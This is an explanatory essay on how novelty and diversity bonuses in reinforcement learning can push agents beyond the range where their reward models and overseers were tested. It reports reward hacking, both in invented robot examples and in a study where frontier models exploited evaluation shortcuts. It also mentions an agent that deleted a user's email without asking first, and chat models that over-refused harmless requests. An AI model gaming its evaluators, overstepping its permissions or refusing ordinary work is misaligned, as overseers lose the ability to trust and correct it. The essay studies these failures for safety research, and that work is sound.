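# Rewarding AI Agents for New Behaviour Beyond the Range Where Their Evaluators Were Tested

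## Diversity rewards, evaluators and the range in which evaluators are tested

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chat assistants and coding tools. Many developers also reward the agent for behaviour that differs from its past behaviour, its other attempts at the same task, or the behaviour of other agents. Any part of a training objective that rewards difference in this way is diversity pressure. The most common kind is a novelty bonus, a reward that increases the more a behaviour differs from earlier behaviour.

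An evaluator has a track record only on the kinds of behaviour people have tested it on. An agent that receives bonuses for new behaviour may move outside that range. How often this happens, and how much it matters, depends on how the scores and bonuses work.

### Policy, reward and the KL penalty

The policy of a household robot that clears the table is a rule, in practice a neural network, that turns camera images and sensor readings into a probability for each possible movement. The reward is a number that arrives during or after the job, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. A language model fits the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), with a reward that usually comes once, when the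 answer is complete.

Nobody can write down a formula for a well-cleared table. So the developers show people pairs of video clips, ask which robot did better, and train a second network to predict the verdicts. That network is the reward model. The standard recipe, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out for language models, minimises

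−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where R is the score and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on this pushes the preferred clip's score above the other's. It fixes only differences between scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself.

An evaluator is anything that scores or vets behaviour. It can be a reward model, a person watching a robot, a language model that grades answers (an AI judge), a program that checks answers, or a safety filter that blocks some of them.

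The robot also did not start from nothing. It began by imitating people who clear tables, and that starting model, the reference policy, already behaves sensibly. Developers often charge the new policy for drifting away from it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the objective as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

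Here x is the task, y the behaviour, π the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy and β the weight on drift from the reference policy. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the behaviour that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable that behaviour is under the new policy than under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy slid the plates along the counter once in a thousand dinners and the new policy does it every time. The divergence is then log 1000, about 6.9. Training therefore heavily penalises behaviour that the reference policy hardly ever produced, and a novelty bonus added to r can offset some of the penalty.

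The KL penalty exists because reward models are approximations, and training too hard against an approximation eventually does harm. The classic measurement of this effect, called reward over-optimisation, is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of data,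 and found that the achievable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the useful KL budget therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

### Why developers pay for difference

Training on the reward alone narrows the robot's behaviour. If the robot discovers early on that stacking all the plates and carrying them in one trip scores well, it does this more often, so training reinforces it more often, which makes it more frequent still. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in language models whose reward comes from a checker that scores every correct answer equally. One correct solution gains a small lead by chance, and reinforcement widens it. As an alternative becomes rare, its probability of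 appearing in a training batch and its expected effect on the update both approach zero, which makes the narrowing hard to undo.

The study measured how much models' correct answers varied on problems with many solutions. Before training, a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, it did so for as few as 22. The largest models vary their solutions even less. On problems with up to 355 correct solutions, the effective number of solutions was below 1.5 for each of the seven frontier models in the study.

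Relying on a favourite solution is fine for someone who needs one working program, but it becomes a problem when the favourite is not the best available or stops working. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a pattern that several groups have found, in which success on a single attempt improves during training while success over many attempts often gets worse. The model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, but loses some of the unlikely answers that would have solved harder ones. Relying on one solution also makes a system less robust. A robot that knows only the one-trip method has no alternative if a chair blocks the way to the sink. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) formalise this concern in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, where the uniquely best policy under their robustness criterion spreads its probability evenly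 over all the correct answers.

Users sometimes want varied answers. Li and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B four times to name one shop to try first for a leather wallet, and got Amazon each time.

One remedy that doesn't use a novelty bonus, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, is to store an example of each correct solution that the model finds and rehearse all of them equally. Novelty bonuses, however, need little computation and are easy to add, and they are now widely used.

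### What each bonus compares behaviour with

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives a general form in which the agent trains on the task reward plus a weighted bonus. I will write the weight as λ.

The oldest bonus works by counting. The agent keeps a tally N(s) of its visits to each state s, and a visit earns

λ / √N(s)

so the first visit pays λ, the fourth half of that and the hundredth a tenth. The square root comes from statistics: uncertainty about a state shrinks as one over the square root of the number of observations. A kitchen never looks exactly the same twice, though, so a raw tally is useless to a robot with a camera. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with a pseudo-count. They fit a model that assigns each image a probability given all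 the images so far, then check how much that probability rises after one more occurrence. A steep rise marks an unfamiliar image. With probability ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and it takes the place of N(s). Their test was Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with so few points on offer that most agents of the time scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. "New" here means rarely visited by this agent.

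Random network distillation, from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does without a tally. One network, the target, has random weights that never change, and it turns an observation x into a list of numbers f(x). A second network, the predictor, trains on the agent's own observations to reproduce those numbers as f̂(x). The bonus is the squared error:

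‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the error is high where the agent has seldom been. Predicting the target's output avoids a problem with earlier methods, which rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. Under those methods, an agent can get stuck watching a television showing static, because static never becomes predictable. The target's output depends only on x, so the predictor can always learn it. On the game Montezuma's Revenge, the method averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for the same training algorithm without the bonus and 4,753 for an average human. On Solaris, another game, the bonus made no real difference.

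The size of this bonus is hard to interpret. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that it is a distance with no fixed scale, and that how quickly it fades with repeated visits depends on the details of training. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the bonus some theoretical support by proving that, for idealised networks of infinite width, the expected error equals the disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks. Whether the bonus is read as a distance or as disagreement, "new" means unlike the observations this agent has collected.

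Rewarding an agent for reaching states that are rare in its past can favour dangerous behaviour. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had picked up all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with hazards, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They tentatively suggest that such states stay rare in the agent's past because they are hard to reach.

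Skill discovery compares the agent with itself in another way. In DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, draw a skill number z at random before each episode and let the policy depend on it. A second network, the discriminator, guesses z from the state s. The agent earns

log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true skill and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With ten equally likely skills, a state that leaves the discriminator at chance pays nothing, and one that makes it 90 per cent sure pays about 2.2. There is no task reward at all. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, hop and do backflips, and also to fall over, which pays just as well if no other skill does it. "New" means distinguishable from the agent's other current skills, so a skill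 can go on earning long after it has stopped being a novelty in any ordinary sense.

An entropy bonus is simpler. It pays for keeping several options open in each state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

with the sum running over the possible actions a. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when the policy always picks the same one. The bonus involves no memory of past behaviour. In effect it compares the policy with an even spread over the available actions, much as the KL penalty compares it with the reference policy. For a language model the actions are tokens, and Yang and colleagues note that a model can vary its wording a great deal while following one underlying strategy throughout.

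The form now most common in language-model training looks at other attempts at the same prompt. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples a group of K answers and scores each against the group's average. A diversity term adds the mean distance d from an answer to the rest of its group:

D(yᵢ) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over j ≠ i

Li and colleagues set d to 1 when a trained classifier labels two answers as different in meaning, and to 0 otherwise. If two of four programming jokes use the same pun about bugs, those two each have a D of 2/3 and the other two each have a D of 1. The researchers then multiply D by the quality score, so an answer with zero quality gets no reward, however unusual it is. A stricter version is a gate, which gives the bonus only after the behaviour has passed another check.

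Researchers measure the distance in several ways. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares the classifier version with one that uses the angle between numerical representations of the answers. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) measures how far an answer lies from the centre of its subgroup, and rewards that distance only when the subgroup is spread out enough.

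A diversity bonus with a large weight λ may still put little pressure on a model to vary its answers. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO passes on less than half of a symmetric pairwise bonus. An answer that differs from the others in its group raises their diversity scores as well as its own, so subtracting the group average cancels much of the gain. GRPO passes on none of the bonus with two samples, a third with four and three sevenths with eight. The bonus also rewards an answer only for differing from the few others sampled at the same time, so a joke the model has told many times still counts as new if the other samples are different jokes.

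### The tested range

An evaluator's tested range is the set of behaviours and situations on which someone has measured its accuracy and found it adequate. What counts as adequate depends on the use, since an error rate that is acceptable for ranking jokes is too high for a robot that handles knives. Outside the range the evaluator may still be right, but nobody has checked. A related term, "out of distribution", describes behaviour unlike the data on which a model was trained or tested.

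Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, for example, generated 100,000 comparisons and reserved a tenth. The reserved pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so a good result only shows that the model works on similar behaviour. Public benchmarks test a somewhat wider range. Liu and colleagues list RewardBench, which presents a better and a worse answer to prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, and reWordBench, which rewrites the inputs without changing their meaning to see whether the ranking holds. They also warn that accuracy on such pairs may not predict how well a reward model works as a training signal. If every test clip of the kitchen robot shows plates being carried by hand, then sliding plates along the counter is outside the tested range, however high the accuracy.

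Developers test human overseers less systematically. They can slip in cases with known answers or measure how often two people agree, but these checks work only where there is a right answer. Yang and colleagues observe that human annotators disagree substantially on creative work, so it is unclear what accuracy would mean there. The conditions in which people judge also matter. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes labellers' judgments in a controlled setting as a proxy for what users will want later. An overseer who has proved reliable on thirty-second clips from one camera has not been tested on an hour of cooking, or on what happens out of view behind the refrigerator door.

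A program that checks answers is safer within its specification. It might compare a number with the known solution or run code through unit tests, which are small trials with fixed inputs and expected outputs. Developers test the checker on solutions they know are right or wrong, so its tested range covers only the kinds of solution they tried. There is also still a gap between the specification and what the developers intended. Suppose a scale under a dish rack checks whether a robot has delivered the plates. The developers tested the scale with plates and with an empty rack, but never with a bag of flour. If the robot learns to drop flour on the rack, it is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of doing what the developers intended.

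Safety filters can let harmful content through or block harmless content, so they need to be tested for both errors. Lambert cites Llama Guard and WildGuard, models that screen the prompts and responses of chat systems. Developers run such filters on labelled examples and count each type of error. Counting wrongly blocked content matters because it is easy to make a model too cautious; some chat models of 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. For robots, engineers sometimes prove that certain states or actions are safe under stated assumptions, instead of testing on examples. The agent must then stay within that safe set, and the guarantee applies only where the assumptions hold.

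The five bonuses compare the robot's behaviour with its own past, its other skills, an even spread of actions or its other attempts. None compares it with the clips, cases or examples on which someone tested the evaluator, so the size of a bonus is not a reliable sign of whether a behaviour has been tested. On its first day, the robot earns a large count bonus for carrying a plate to the sink, even though the reward model's test clips cover that behaviour thoroughly. After ten thousand repetitions, it earns almost no bonus for sliding plates along the counter, though that behaviour is still untested. Bonuses do widen coverage, meaning how much of the space of relevant behaviour the collected data include, but those data extend the tested range only if someone checks the evaluator against them.

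The KL penalty is more closely connected to the tested range, though only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, drew their comparisons from answers that the reference policy had produced. In that setup, an agent that stays near the reference policy also tends to stay near behaviour that the evaluator's data include. The connection is loose, however, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton caution that a very small but well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

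## The argument that rewarding new behaviour outruns oversight

A novelty bonus takes no account of where people have tested the evaluator, so one might expect it to lead an agent outside the tested range only now and then, by accident. The worry about diversity pressure is that it does so systematically. No single work states the whole argument. It comes together from research on reward models, on learning from fixed datasets and on open-ended search, and it rests on four premises:

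1. Behaviour that is new to the agent tends to be new to the evaluator.
2. Evaluators make more errors on behaviour that is less familiar to them.
3. Training exploits these errors, or nobody notices them.
4. Developers renew evaluators more slowly than training changes the agent.

If all four claims hold, a bonus for new behaviour keeps moving the agent towards behaviour where its scores are less reliable, and the corrections come too late. Each claim is empirical and can be true of one training setup and false of another. Only the distance that a bonus of a given size moves the agent can be derived mathematically.

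### Support for the premises

Whether behaviour that is new for the agent is also new for the evaluator depends on where the evaluator's data came from. Language-model developers usually collect the reward model's comparisons from the same starting model that reinforcement learning then trains, so an answer that is unusual for the agent is also rare in the reward model's data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how answers resemble that data less and less as training goes on, which results in reward over-optimisation. Behaviour that is new for a kitchen robot would be less likely to be new for its evaluator if the developers had collected test clips from many other robots.

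Ackermann and colleagues also prove a limited version of the claim that reward models make more errors on unfamiliar answers. They consider a reward model fitted, as well as its design allows, to unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers. On a later policy's answers, this reward model can do no better than one fitted to those later answers, and in general it does worse. The proof assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which is realistic. It does not establish how large the error is or whether it grows steadily with distance from the starting model, which only measurement can show.

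An agent can exploit an error without intending to. If a reward model overrates one unfamiliar behaviour and underrates another, training makes the first more common and eliminates the second. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence on how often unusual solutions are exploits. Seven frontier models each made three attempts at 36 long research and engineering tasks with automatic checkers, and the researchers examined each model's best attempt at each task. Of these 252 solutions, 111 layered known techniques, 16 exploited a shortcut specific to the evaluation, and only 3 were new approaches that survived the researchers' manual review. Exploits were therefore about five times as common as new approaches that passed review. But half of the exploits came from one model, GPT-5.5, and the agents were not rewarded for novelty. The result makes it plausible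 that a novelty bonus would produce more exploits, but the study did not test this.

A reward model's error can also do harm without raising the score. Suppose the model gives the same score to a safe and an unsafe way for a robot to carry knives. The score alone doesn't push the robot towards the unsafe way, but a novelty bonus might if that way is rarer, and the scores wouldn't show the change.

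The premise about renewal depends mostly on budgets and schedules. Ackermann and colleagues judge it computationally infeasible to retrain the reward model after every policy update, and new human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. They instead reuse the old comparisons, giving more weight to those between answers that the current policy would produce. For each answer in a comparison, they divide its current probability by its probability at the start, then multiply the two ratios to get the comparison's weight. If both answers have become 30 times more likely, the comparison counts 900 times. Their bound on the reward model's remaining error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so the guarantee is weakest where the policy has moved furthest from its starting point, and a novelty bonus encourages such movement.

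Others try to make the reward model adapt faster. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model and updates a small component at every training round, without retraining the rest. If a developer could update an evaluator that fast and show that the updated version was accurate, the argument's premise would be false for that system.

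### How far a bonus moves the agent

With a bonus b added at weight λ, the KL-penalised objective becomes

maximise E[r(y) + λ · b(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy and β, as before, is the weight of the KL penalty. Let the bonus be

b(y) = −log ρ(y)

where ρ(y) is the probability of y according to whatever record of behaviour the bonus uses for comparison. A behaviour with a probability of one half earns about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand earns 6.9.

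*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) works out the best policy for the case with a score and no bonus. The bonus only changes what counts as the score, so the same steps apply. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one behaviour to another cannot raise the objective, which means that the marginal gain must be the same for every behaviour:

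r(y) + λ · b(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) = constant

Solving for log π(y), taking exponentials and putting in the formula for b gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · ρ(y)^(−λ/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The optimal policy starts from the reference policy's habits and shifts them towards high scores. The bonus enters as a negative power of ρ, which multiplies the probability of rare behaviour by more than that of common behaviour.

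Now suppose the bonus compares behaviour with the reference policy, so that ρ = π₀. The two factors combine into π₀(y) raised to the power 1 − λ/β. At λ = β the exponent is zero and the reference policy drops out of the formula, so the agent no longer favours behaviour for being likely under the starting model. All that remains of the KL penalty is an entropy bonus, which favours spreading probability evenly. When λ exceeds β, the agent favours behaviour because it was unlikely under the reference policy.

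*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses a bonus much like this. A language model gets extra reward for solutions that contain tokens that were improbable under the frozen starting model. The researchers froze the comparison because a comparison with the current policy would drift towards whatever the model already does well. They also kept the bonus's weight small and gave it only for correct solutions, so the full effect in the formula doesn't arise there.

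An invented example shows the sizes involved. The kitchen robot's reference policy carries plates by hand 90 per cent of the time and slides them along the counter 9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 1 per cent, it gathers up the tablecloth with everything inside. The reward model gives all three methods the same score on average. It misjudges 5 per cent of the attempts by hand, 20 per cent of those along the counter and 45 per cent of those with the tablecloth. With ρ = π₀, the optimal policy is:

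| Bonus weight λ/β | By hand | Along the counter | Tablecloth | Average evaluator error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 6.75% |
| 1/2 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 11.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 42.1% |

The first row is an instance of a theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), which states that under a KL penalty, options with equal rewards keep their initial relative shares. In the other rows, the average error rises because the mixture of methods changes, while the reward model's accuracy on each method stays the same. If the reward model misjudged 5 per cent of attempts by every method, the average would stay at 5 per cent whatever the bonus. The formula proves that the bonus shifts probability towards rare behaviour, but concluding that this shift increases error also requires the premises about unfamiliarity.

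The problem gets worse when the robot can exploit an error in the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates the tablecloth by β because the counter looks clean afterwards. This multiplies the tablecloth's weight by e, about 2.7. Without a bonus, the tablecloth's share rises from 1 per cent to only 2.7 per cent, because the reference policy still keeps it low. With a bonus of half β, the share reaches 18 per cent. With a bonus of the full β, it reaches 58 per cent, which makes the tablecloth the robot's main way of clearing a table.

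How strong the effect is depends on what ρ records. If the bonus compares behaviour with the robot's own current policy, ρ changes as the policy does, and the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β))^(β/(β+λ))

With equal scores and λ = β, the shares are about 70, 22 and 7 per cent, the same as a bonus of half that weight gives against a fixed reference. However large its weight, this bonus can only bring the three shares closer to equality, so it cannot give the tablecloth the largest share. A bonus tied to a fixed starting model is therefore more dangerous at large weights. Real training may also stop well short of the optimum or, like GRPO, apply less than half of some bonuses.

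### Subtracting the bonus instead

One branch of reinforcement learning already treats novelty as a warning. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of past driving, and cannot try anything out. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, meaning the total reward that will follow, by working backwards from the next state s′:

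target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over all possible next actions a′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Some of those actions never occur in the records, so their estimated values are guesses. Taking the maximum selects the most inflated guess, and the calculation then passes that overestimate back to earlier states.

Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, take an ordinary novelty bonus and subtract it. Where to subtract it matters. Taking it off the reward r would achieve almost nothing, because the agent trains only on recorded actions, for which the bonus is close to zero. They take it off the value of the next action instead:

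target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

An unfamiliar action now has to look good by a wide margin to have any influence. The researchers also show that this method is a limiting case of a KL penalty that pulls the agent towards a policy built from the bonus, in which the most familiar actions are the most likely. As a rough comparison, in the kitchen robot example, subtracting the bonus at half the weight of the KL penalty changes the shares to about 97, 3 and 0.1 per cent and lowers the average evaluator error from 6.75 to about 5.5 per cent.

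In tests with simulated walking robots and robotic hands, the method performed about as well as the best alternatives of its time. The bonus in those tests was the error of a network that compresses and reconstructs state-action pairs, which is larger for unfamiliar pairs. Random network distillation did badly, and Rezaeifar and colleagues suspected that it could not tell familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the experiment and found that it could, about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. It had done badly because the policy could not learn to reduce the penalty. After a change in how the fixed network combines states with actions, random network distillation matched ensembles that need much more computation. So random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues devised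 for exploration, also works as a signal for staying where estimates are reliable.

This supports the link between novelty and error, but the link is tighter in offline learning than it usually is. The bonus there measures distance from the same records that produced the value estimates, so behaviour is new to the agent exactly when it is new to the evaluator. When an agent explores, its bonus instead measures distance from its own past experience, which may overlap with the evaluator's data a lot or hardly at all.

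The kind of error differs too. Rezaeifar and colleagues point out that when an agent is free to act and overvalues an action, it tries the action, receives the real return and lowers its estimate. That is a good reason to encourage exploration, but it only corrects the agent's prediction of its score. If the reward model itself overrates the tablecloth, the robot tries the tablecloth, receives the inflated score and learns to predict it accurately, so someone outside the loop has to catch the mistake.

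### Creativity against control

Adding a bonus for new behaviour to a task reward is a mild form of diversity pressure. Open-ended search is the extreme form. It has no fixed goal and aims to keep producing new things, often by imitating biological evolution. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that such systems have a basic tension between creativity and control, and they attribute the tension to the designer's indirect influence on the result.

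They distinguish between what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary training, the reward closely matches what the designer wants. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. In open-ended search, the reward is a guess about the conditions from which something good might emerge. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction and happened to produce human intelligence, which was not part of that reward. Humans then pursued aims of their own and invented birth control. This problem is deeper than the one raised in the argument about reward models, because an inaccurate evaluator can at least be compared with what it was meant to measure, while the reward in open-ended search was never meant to measure the quality or safety of the final product.

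Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the possibility of control. They cite breeders who tamed foxes within 30 generations as evidence that the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping. Against this, they cite the cane toads released in Australia, which damaged the ecology without reducing the original pest problem. They compare the choice to one between a society where scientists study and share whatever they like and one where a central agency decides what they study and share. They say it is unclear how to get most of the benefit at little risk, and they offer "few confident recommendations".

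Their most useful contribution here is a problem they call selective discovery, which is how to find the good parts of a search space without ever trying the catastrophic ones. They suggest a test in which an algorithm must find as many new ways of moving a robot as possible without once running a controller that hits a wall. This adds to the four premises because even a perfectly accurate evaluator would not prevent a collision if it scored behaviour only after the event.

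### Certificates that later outputs outrun

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues state the worry formally in *Position*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They take their definition of open-endedness from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). In that definition, a system produces a series of outputs A₁, A₂ and so on, such as designs, programs or behaviours. An observer who has seen the outputs up to time t has a predictive model M_t, whose error in predicting output A is L(M_t, A).

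The system shows novelty if, for every time t and every later time u, there is a still later time v at which

E[L(M_t, A_u)] < E[L(M_t, A_v)]

An observer who stops learning at time t will thus always meet later outputs that are harder to predict than earlier ones. The system is learnable if, for all times t < u < v,

E[L(M_u, A_v)] < E[L(M_t, A_v)]

so that an observer who has watched for longer predicts better. Television static fails this second condition, because watching more of it doesn't help.

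Safety enters through a measure of harm, h. The observer certifies an output as acceptably safe at time t if the expected harm, given M_t, is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails over time if

E[h(A_u) | M_t] ≤ ε and E[h(A_v) | M_t] > ε, for some t < u < v

Suppose an inspector watches the kitchen robot carry plates in January and certifies its behaviour for February. By June the robot is using the tablecloth, and the January certificate no longer describes what it does.

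The definitions make the problem precise, but they do not establish that new behaviour will outrun oversight. The novelty condition concerns an observer who has stopped learning. The learnability condition has the opposite implication for an observer who keeps watching, because each update improves prediction. Neither condition determines whether the updates are frequent enough or good enough, so the premise about slow renewal still needs evidence.

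That new behaviour will be harmful is also a separate assumption. An output can be hard to predict and harmless, like a surprising joke. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone do not imply a failure of alignment with human values. Their safety condition likewise describes a way a certificate can fail, but does not show that any system will produce such a failure.

The formula also leaves out the case that matters most for oversight, in which an output's estimated risk stays below ε but its actual harm is high. Both expected harms in the condition rely on the same observer model, M_t, so the certificate, as written, fails when the observer's own estimate of risk exceeds the threshold. An observer with such an estimate has at least some warning.

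*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* comes closer to making this argument. Informed oversight requires people to understand, at least in part, why a new output matters, and this becomes harder as outputs grow more complex. By the paper's definition, a system that people could no longer learn from would also stop being open-ended, at least for human observers. The definition therefore requires that people can follow the system, but it does not ensure that a system built for novelty will meet that requirement.

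The incidents in Sheth and colleagues' paper support the argument less strongly than the theory does. In one, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's email after the program that condenses the agent's working memory dropped an instruction to ask first. This was a failure of oversight in a long-running agent, but the agent was pursuing its task, and the account involves no reward for new behaviour.

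### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers have an obvious reply to all this: design the bonus so that the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pay the agent for each move from s to s′ the difference

F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

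The potential works like height on a hillside. If a robot earned points for every step towards the sink and lost none for stepping back, it could collect points forever by pacing to and fro. With a potential, stepping back costs what stepping forward earned. Over a whole episode of N steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is

γ^N · Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ is the same whatever the agent does, so Φ(s₀) cannot affect which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, except one that only rescales the reward.

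The last state s_N causes more trouble, because the agent influences where an episode ends. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, explain that the leftover term can change the best policy in tasks that finish, and that setting the potential to zero at the final step removes the term. Ordinary novelty bonuses do not have the required form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that they can make novelty more rewarding than finishing the task. Forbes and colleagues devised a way to convert most of these bonuses to the required form, which kept agents in two small grid worlds from settling on inferior policies. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extended the theory by letting the potential depend on what the agent has learned so far, so that shaping can reward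 gathering information.

The leftover term is easy to get wrong. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use as their potential how much a language model's answer differs from the others in its group, and they state that the best policy is unchanged. But the bonus, added up over a complete answer, equals the diversity of the finished answer times a discount, which is the term Forbes and colleagues warn about. The more unusual of two correct answers therefore gets a larger reward, so the method is a plain diversity bonus. It may still be a good one, since it improved results on mathematics tests, and on tests outside mathematics by 3.2 points over the same algorithm without it. Hu and colleagues also give the bonus only to correct answers, to guard against reward hacking.

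A correctly built potential blocks the effect in the kitchen example because it adds the same constant to every behaviour's total, so the optimal shares stay at 90, 9 and 1 per cent. But many developers use diversity bonuses because they want the finished model to give varied answers, and a bonus that does not change the best policy cannot provide that variety.

The reply also doesn't address the main worry, which is whether the evaluator's score is accurate. The theorems show that the bonuses preserve the best policy for a given reward, which here is that score. Lidayan and colleagues can prove that certain bonuses are immune to reward hacking because they define reward hacking as maximising the combined reward at the expense of the real one. If the real reward in their sense is a reward model that overrates the tablecloth, the bonuses preserve whichever policy is best under the inflated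 score.

The theorems also do not limit what the agent does before it reaches the optimum. An exploration bonus works by changing behaviour during training, so the robot still tries the unfamiliar methods and may break things, and the reward model still has to score those attempts.

### Where the argument fails

Rewarding diversity often leads to behaviour that the evaluator can already judge. If a chat model recommends four different shops for leather wallets instead of naming Amazon four times, a reward model trained on ordinary shopping advice can judge all four answers. The robot could likewise alternate between two ways of carrying plates that its test clips cover equally well. In these cases, the premise that behaviour new to the agent is also new to the evaluator is false, and the bonus does not reduce the evaluator's accuracy.

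Giving the novelty bonus only to behaviour that passes a check can keep the bonus within the range where the evaluator was tested, provided the check is sound. *ExTra* (2026) rewards a language model for answers unlike those in a stored memory, but only if they are correct, so the method does not encourage new kinds of failure. For a mathematics problem with a known numerical answer, strange reasoning that ends in the right number is usually harmless. With a weaker check, however, failures can earn the bonus too. A bag of flour that registers as a stack of plates on the dish-rack scale would pass the check and earn the novelty bonus as well.

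*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dropping the bonus and drawing diversity from doubt about the evaluator instead. The agent trains against a range of possible reward functions and learns different behaviours to suit them. This gives it a reason to vary its behaviour where the correct reward is uncertain, but not to seek out the unfamiliar for its own sake. How well this works on unfamiliar behaviour depends on whether the range includes a reward function close to the correct one for that behaviour.

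Whether oversight keeps up also depends on how fast behaviour changes. POET is an open-ended system that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated robots that run them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* notes that each change to a course is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its current form. An overseer of such a system who updates regularly may well keep up.

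In some settings the agent cannot get beyond what the evaluator covers. The same paper discusses AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Even there, the rate at which it gained new abilities began to level off. A world with fixed rules eventually has little new left to learn. The clearest case is Go, where the rules assign a winner to every finished game. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, found moves that startled professionals, but the rules still determined the winner as reliably as in any other game.

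## The argument that diversity widens what overseers can judge

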